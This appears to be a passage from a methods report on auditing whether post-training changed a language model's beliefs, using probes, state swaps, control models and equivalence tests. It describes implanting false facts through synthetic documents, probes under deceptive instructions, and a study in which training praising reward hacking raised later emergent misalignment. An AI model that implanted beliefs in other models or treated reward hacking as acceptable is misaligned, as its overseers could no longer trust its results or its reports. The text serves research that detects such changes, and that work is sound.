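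Prompting also flipped the probes. On this measure alone, a model given a persuasive system prompt looked much like one trained on 20 million tokens of documents, but the prompted model often dropped the belief as soon as someone questioned it. A flipped probe therefore shows that a model currently treats the claim as true, but the model may stop doing so once the prompt is removed.

Repeating the measurement while challenging the belief helps. Adding a statement to the system prompt that the models had been trained on something false lowered probe scores more for prompted beliefs than for document-trained ones. An auditor can add the same statement to the prompts of both versions and check whether the score returns to its earlier level.

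Sutradhar and Roger found a similar conflict with a different internal measurement. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each preceded by a prompt stating the fact, so that the model would treat any new fact stated in such a prompt as true. To look for signs of disbelief, they decoded the middle layers' states into words and counted those such as "false" and "wrong". A false fact in the prompt produced many such words in the original model, but in the trained model it produced about as few as a true fact. Under repeated push-back, however, the trained model gave up the fact more often than models trained on that fact alone.

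Sutradhar and Roger's method is practical for auditors because one model can supply thousands of test claims instead of one. A model trained with 10,000 facts acted on new false facts in 86 percent of its answers to simple questions, compared with 9 percent for the original model. They then rewarded the model for not mentioning where the fact came from, which raised its score on their main measure of belief but, they warn, also made that measure harder to trust. An audit's result is likewise harder to trust if the auditor adjusts a known-change model until the audit detects the change.

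A truth probe trained on plain text can still work inside a chat template. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, such a probe still ranked true statements above false ones, with an AUC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen3 8B. An instruction to deceive can cause more trouble. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends training truth probes on both honest and deceptive contexts where labeled examples exist, because a score below chance doesn't show that the model no longer represents the truth. It also warns against probes that learn to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions instead of detecting lies. Such probes still separated the two kinds of instruction when the researchers inserted responses that asserted nothing.

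### Adversarial probes

An ordinary probe measures whether an implanted fact resembles other truths. Slocum and colleagues also tested whether any linear probe could tell implanted false facts from true ones. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of documents for both, and added 20 facts they had not implanted. For each of the 60 facts, they trained a probe to separate true from false statements about the other 59, then tested it on the one left out. This probe is adversarial because its training data includes other implanted falsehoods.

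These probes detected most of the false facts, including some that the ordinary probes had missed. They missed all of the false events dated after the training data ended and three of the five dated before then. The most plausible falsehoods had become linearly indistinguishable from real knowledge, at least for this kind of probe at the layer tested.

The implanted true facts were an important control. Without them, the probes detected more of the false events, probably because they could respond to any trace of synthetic documents.

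A model may believe a fact even if a probe can distinguish it from other facts. The synthetic documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and part of what the probe detected seemed to be whether something was normal or unusual. Another part responded to hypothetical scenarios. A person may likewise remember that a fact was surprising and still believe it. In an audit of post-training, an adversarial probe could separate newly learned claims from old ones simply because the new ones came from chat data. An auditor using such a probe needs to include true facts that the model also learned in post-training for comparison.

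### What these models leave untested

Slocum and colleagues started from an instruct model and tested the result against it. Both versions had a chat template, an assistant character and similar confidence. A base model and an assistant differ in all three, so a method could do well on the Slocum models and still mistake a new character for a new belief.

To close this gap, the auditor can build the known change into post-training. Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic conversations implanted facts as effectively as documents did, provided the model also trained on the user's side of the conversation. An auditor could fine-tune one copy of an open base model such as OLMo 2 on its published conversations, and a second copy on the same conversations plus several thousand in which Bokaro is in China. Both copies would acquire the assistant's manner, but only the second should acquire this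 false belief as well.

Slocum and colleagues also trained a model on conversations whose system prompt called the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. Without that prompt, the model did not believe the facts. With the prompt, such a model would make a good changed-speech control, because it was trained extensively on the false answers. Merely warning that a document was false hardly weakened belief in the plausible facts, so an auditor can't create changed speech just by labeling the training text as false.

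Passing every test of depth still does not prove that a belief is deep. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behavior. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, for instance by ending a program before the tests run. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, applied this view in related tasks, defended it in debate and approved of its own hacks.

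Next, they trained the model on programming problems that it could solve only by cheating. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, but earlier work had found that using a training prompt that calls the hacks acceptable prevents it. If the document-trained model had fully absorbed the same idea, that should have protected it too. Instead, its misalignment scores after this training were higher, at 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1 in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents.

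Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and bad character instead of breaking it. The documents' claim was partly a value judgment, so the result may not carry over to a fact about a city. But the result shows that a model can pass tests like those in *Believe It or Not* and still learn from later training as if it didn't hold the belief. A short round of further training on both versions would be a useful extra test if the auditor has the resources.

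### Four verdicts

A changed readout is a kind of reporting change, but it needs its own verdict because the error doesn't depend on the audience. A model that mishandles negation gets the sentence wrong for every audience, even though its internal states contain the right answer, whereas a view suppressed for one audience can still appear in the model's answers to another.

| Evidence | Belief drift | Reporting change | Changed readout | Undetermined |
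|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | New answer on the claim and its consequences, also under challenge | New answer or refusal only for some roles, listeners or formats | New answers on a whole type of question, such as negated sentences | Direction varies with wording, or the model rarely uses the answer words |
| Probes | The claim's calibrated score moves on several probes | The score stays the same | New probes find the truth in both versions, though one version's answers ignore it | Probes disagree, or have no room to move |
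| Exchanged states | States at the claim carry the new answer, while control claims keep theirs | States at the role, template or user's opinion carry it | States that process the question or form the answer carry it, for many claims alike | Nothing transfers, or hybrids behave unlike either version |
| Framings | New answer nearly everywhere | Old answer survives outside the assistant's role | The result depends on the form of the question, whoever speaks | Too few framings work in both versions |

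The row on exchanged states applies mainly to the lower half of the network, because in higher layers, the positions after a claim carry almost any kind of change.

If the answers and internal states both stay within a margin the auditor set beforehand, the auditor can report no drift larger than that margin, but this finding needs its own tests.

### When the evidence conflicts

The auditor should exclude any result that fails its own controls before comparing the remaining evidence. For example, a result fails if a probe scores no better than a classifier given only the words, or if a base model puts only 20 percent of its probability on the answer words.

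Auditors can use the known-change models to judge how much weight the remaining evidence deserves. Suppose the answer to an ordinary probe flips in 20 of 24 models with an altered belief and in 18 of 24 with changed speech. A flip is then only about 1.1 times as likely under drift as under changed speech, so it should hardly affect the verdict. If 18 models in the first group and 3 in the second keep the new answer through a debate, that result is six times as likely under drift. Auditors shouldn't just multiply these ratios, though, because the tests often succeed or fail together.

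*Believe It or Not* gives reason to expect this order. Answers that hold up under challenge should normally count for more than an ordinary probe's results, since prompting easily changed those results. Practical tasks and rough estimates need more care because prompted models also did well on them. Success on these tasks is good evidence that the model has done more than memorize a sentence, but it does little to rule out that the model is consistently playing along.

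The result of swapping states between the two versions should count for more than a probe's result when the swap makes the receiving version give an answer it did not give before, because this shows that the answer depends on those states. A swap that only destroys an answer should count for little.

Concluding that a belief has drifted requires the new answer to appear across many framings, but one framing that reliably produces the old answer can be enough to rule out drift as the whole explanation. If the assistant gives the new answer in every chat, but the same model regularly gives the old answer in letters and forecasts and answers control questions well there, the model still uses the old view. An occasional old answer, like those of the censored Qwen3 models, shows only that the information is available.

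The hardest conflict to resolve is when the post-trained model gives the new answer in every context tested but the probe's reading doesn't change. The auditor should check whether the same probe detected altered beliefs of this kind in the known-change models. If it usually did, the unchanged reading is serious evidence against a change in belief, and the verdict is undetermined. If it didn't, the auditor should try exchanging internal states, and leave the verdict open if that also gives no clear result.

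### Apertus on negated statements

In Apertus, supervised fine-tuning raised the sensitivity of the answers from −0.88 to 4.54, while the probes scored at their maximum both before and after. The best verdict is a changed readout, meaning that fine-tuning changed how the model uses its internal representations to produce answers.

Laubrock found that the base model already judged the plain sentences almost perfectly, so there was no geographical belief to correct, even though the reversal of the probe trained on those sentences looks like belief drift.

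The hybrids' results are consistent with this. With only the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model, the base model's score rose to 1.21, and with the first 12 it reached the maximum. The change was therefore complete well before the layers that produce the final word. The states for the statement itself contributed little to the change. When Laubrock put the statement before the question and inserted the fine-tuned model's states for the statement, the base model's score fell from −2.11 to as low as −3.01.

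The verdict applies only to the statements as a group, so these numbers would not show a change in Apertus's belief about a single city. Nobody has tested these statements in bets, letters or other roles.

### OLMo 3 Think on diverse facts

In OLMo 3 Think, by contrast, post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers on diverse facts from 1.61 to 1.34 and that of the probes from 1.89 to 1.64. The AUC fell from about 0.87 to 0.83 for the answers and from 0.91 to 0.88 for the probes. With 748 pairs, the standard error of each AUC is roughly 0.01, so the choice of statements alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The sensitivity of the answers had already fallen to 1.35 after supervised fine-tuning.

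This fits lost or degraded knowledge. The gap between probes and answers was 0.28 before post-training and 0.30 after it, so the model had less information available but used it about as fully in its answers as before.

But the probes read only the last position of the prompt, and post-training can change the activations there without affecting stored facts. In the same model, the authorship probes at that position lost 0.41 in sensitivity on the newspaper segments and 0.70 on the textbook summaries. Forgotten facts can't explain those losses, because the evidence of whether an AI wrote a text is in the text itself. The information about diverse facts may likewise be intact at an earlier position.

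The test may also have put the model at a disadvantage, because OLMo 3 Think was trained to write out its reasoning before answering and the plain prompt didn't let it. Laubrock didn't exchange states for this judgment either, because post-training had changed the answers too little to locate a difference.

The verdict is therefore undetermined, with degraded knowledge as the leading explanation. Three further measurements could settle much of it:

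- Record the states at the end of each statement. If the loss disappears there, the facts are probably still in the model.
- Compare the pairs that the answers now get wrong with those that the probe now gets wrong. If they are mostly the same pairs, a shared loss of information is more likely than two separate disturbances.
- Let the final model reason inside its template, and ask both versions about consequences of the same facts. Facts that return under these conditions were not lost.

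Even a confirmed loss of the old view would not show what replaced it. A lower average sensitivity could mean that the model has become unsure whether a claim is true or that it now believes the opposite.

### Supporting a finding of no drift

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because a very small test could miss a real difference. To support a finding of no drift, the auditor sets a margin, the smallest change worth detecting, and tests whether the real change is smaller.

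The standard method is an equivalence test made of two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a fall larger than the margin, and the other does the same for a rise. At the usual 5 percent level, both tests succeed if the 90 percent confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin.

Suppose an auditor tests 748 pairs of statements, the two versions disagree on 15 percent of them, and accuracy falls by 0.8 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.15 / 748), or about 1.4 points, and the 90 percent interval for the change runs from −3.1 to +1.5 points. This supports a verdict of no drift if the margin is 5 points, but not if it is 3. With a very large set of statements, a change can be clearly different from zero and still lie within the margin.

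If there is no real change, the number of pairs needed for an 80 percent chance of success is about

n = ((1.645 + 1.28) · √p / m)²,

where p is the share of pairs on which the versions disagree and m is the margin. For p = 0.15, a margin of 5 points requires about 510 pairs and one of 2 points about 3,200. A real change inside the margin raises these numbers, because less room remains before the limit.

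*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) uses 0.84 instead of 1.28 in this formula. That gives only a 60 percent chance of success when there is no real change, because the estimate can fall outside the margin on either side. This doesn't affect Singh's main point that the number of items needed depends on how often two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are.

Averages hide much of this disagreement. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals. Accuracy was identical in 145, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. In another experiment, two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by only 0.58 points on school mathematics problems, but 9.1 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and 8.5 percent from wrong to right. An audit should therefore report the changes in each direction beside the net change,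 even when the equivalence test succeeds.

The choice of margin needs a reason. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the differences of interest between groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and it repeats the test with margins of 3 and 7. To compare two kinds of probe, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) uses a margin of 0.03, twice the measured tolerance between neighboring good layers.

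Auditors can use models with known changes to set lower and upper limits on the margin. The margin should be wider than the changes that unrelated training produces, or harmless training will fail the test. It should also be narrower than the changes in models with an altered belief, or real drift will pass. If no margin meets both conditions, the method can't support a finding of no drift.

### One claim or many

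To test a single claim, the auditor can treat its wordings as the sample, because an equivalence test on a group of statements doesn't show whether any one of them changed. Suppose the margin is half a standard deviation of the control statements, and the change has a standard deviation of 0.6 across wordings. The formula above then gives about 13 wordings, or a few more with the correction for small samples. The wordings have to differ by more than a word or two, since near-copies add little information.

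If nothing had changed, testing 748 claims separately at a 5 percent error rate would produce about 37 false alarms. The Holm correction limits the risk of getting even one false alarm. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by that number minus one, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. With 18 tests, the first threshold is 0.0028.

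This is suitable for a published list of changed beliefs, but it misses many small changes. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, so it is better suited to a first screening. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the claims the auditor flags. Some false alarms are acceptable at this stage if the auditor then examines each flagged claim more closely.

An auditor can conclude that none of the claims drifted only if every claim passes its equivalence test. Testing more claims doesn't raise the risk of reaching that conclusion wrongly, but it quickly lowers the chance that all of them pass. If each of 20 independent tests has an 80 percent chance of passing, all 20 pass only about 1 percent of the time. An auditor will usually have to report a narrower result, such as no drift beyond the margin for 17 claims and no verdict on the other three.

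### What a report must disclose

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original. None had stated a margin in advance, and none came with the individual answers on the tasks in question. Readers could not check any of them. For others to repeat an audit of belief drift, the report needs to include:

- the exact file versions of both checkpoints, the evidence that one descends from the other, and the software, numerical precision and hardware. In Laubrock's study, the same model gave log-odds that differed by up to 0.10 nats on two types of graphics processor.
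- every prompt, both orders of the options, the chat template, and the rule for reading the answers. Singh raised one model's measured accuracy from 23 to 57 percent by changing only the rule that extracted its answers from the text.
- all statements with their answer key, and any that the auditor left out, with the reason.
- the layers and positions of all probes and exchanges, the statements used to train the probes, and the score that the wording alone achieves.
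- how the auditor built the known-change models, which checkpoint they started from, and the detection and false-alarm rates as counts.
- the margin, the number of tests and the correction, with a note of what the auditor decided after seeing results. Laubrock admits to having chosen the set of main tests after looking at all the comparisons, and therefore also gives the results of a stricter correction.
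- the results for each framing and each statement, including the framings that failed.

An auditor who must keep some claims confidential can add a public set of similar claims and release a script that reruns the main analyses on that set and compares the output with the published values. Laubrock did this with negated sentences, which are public, because he could not publish the students' chat messages or the textbook summaries.
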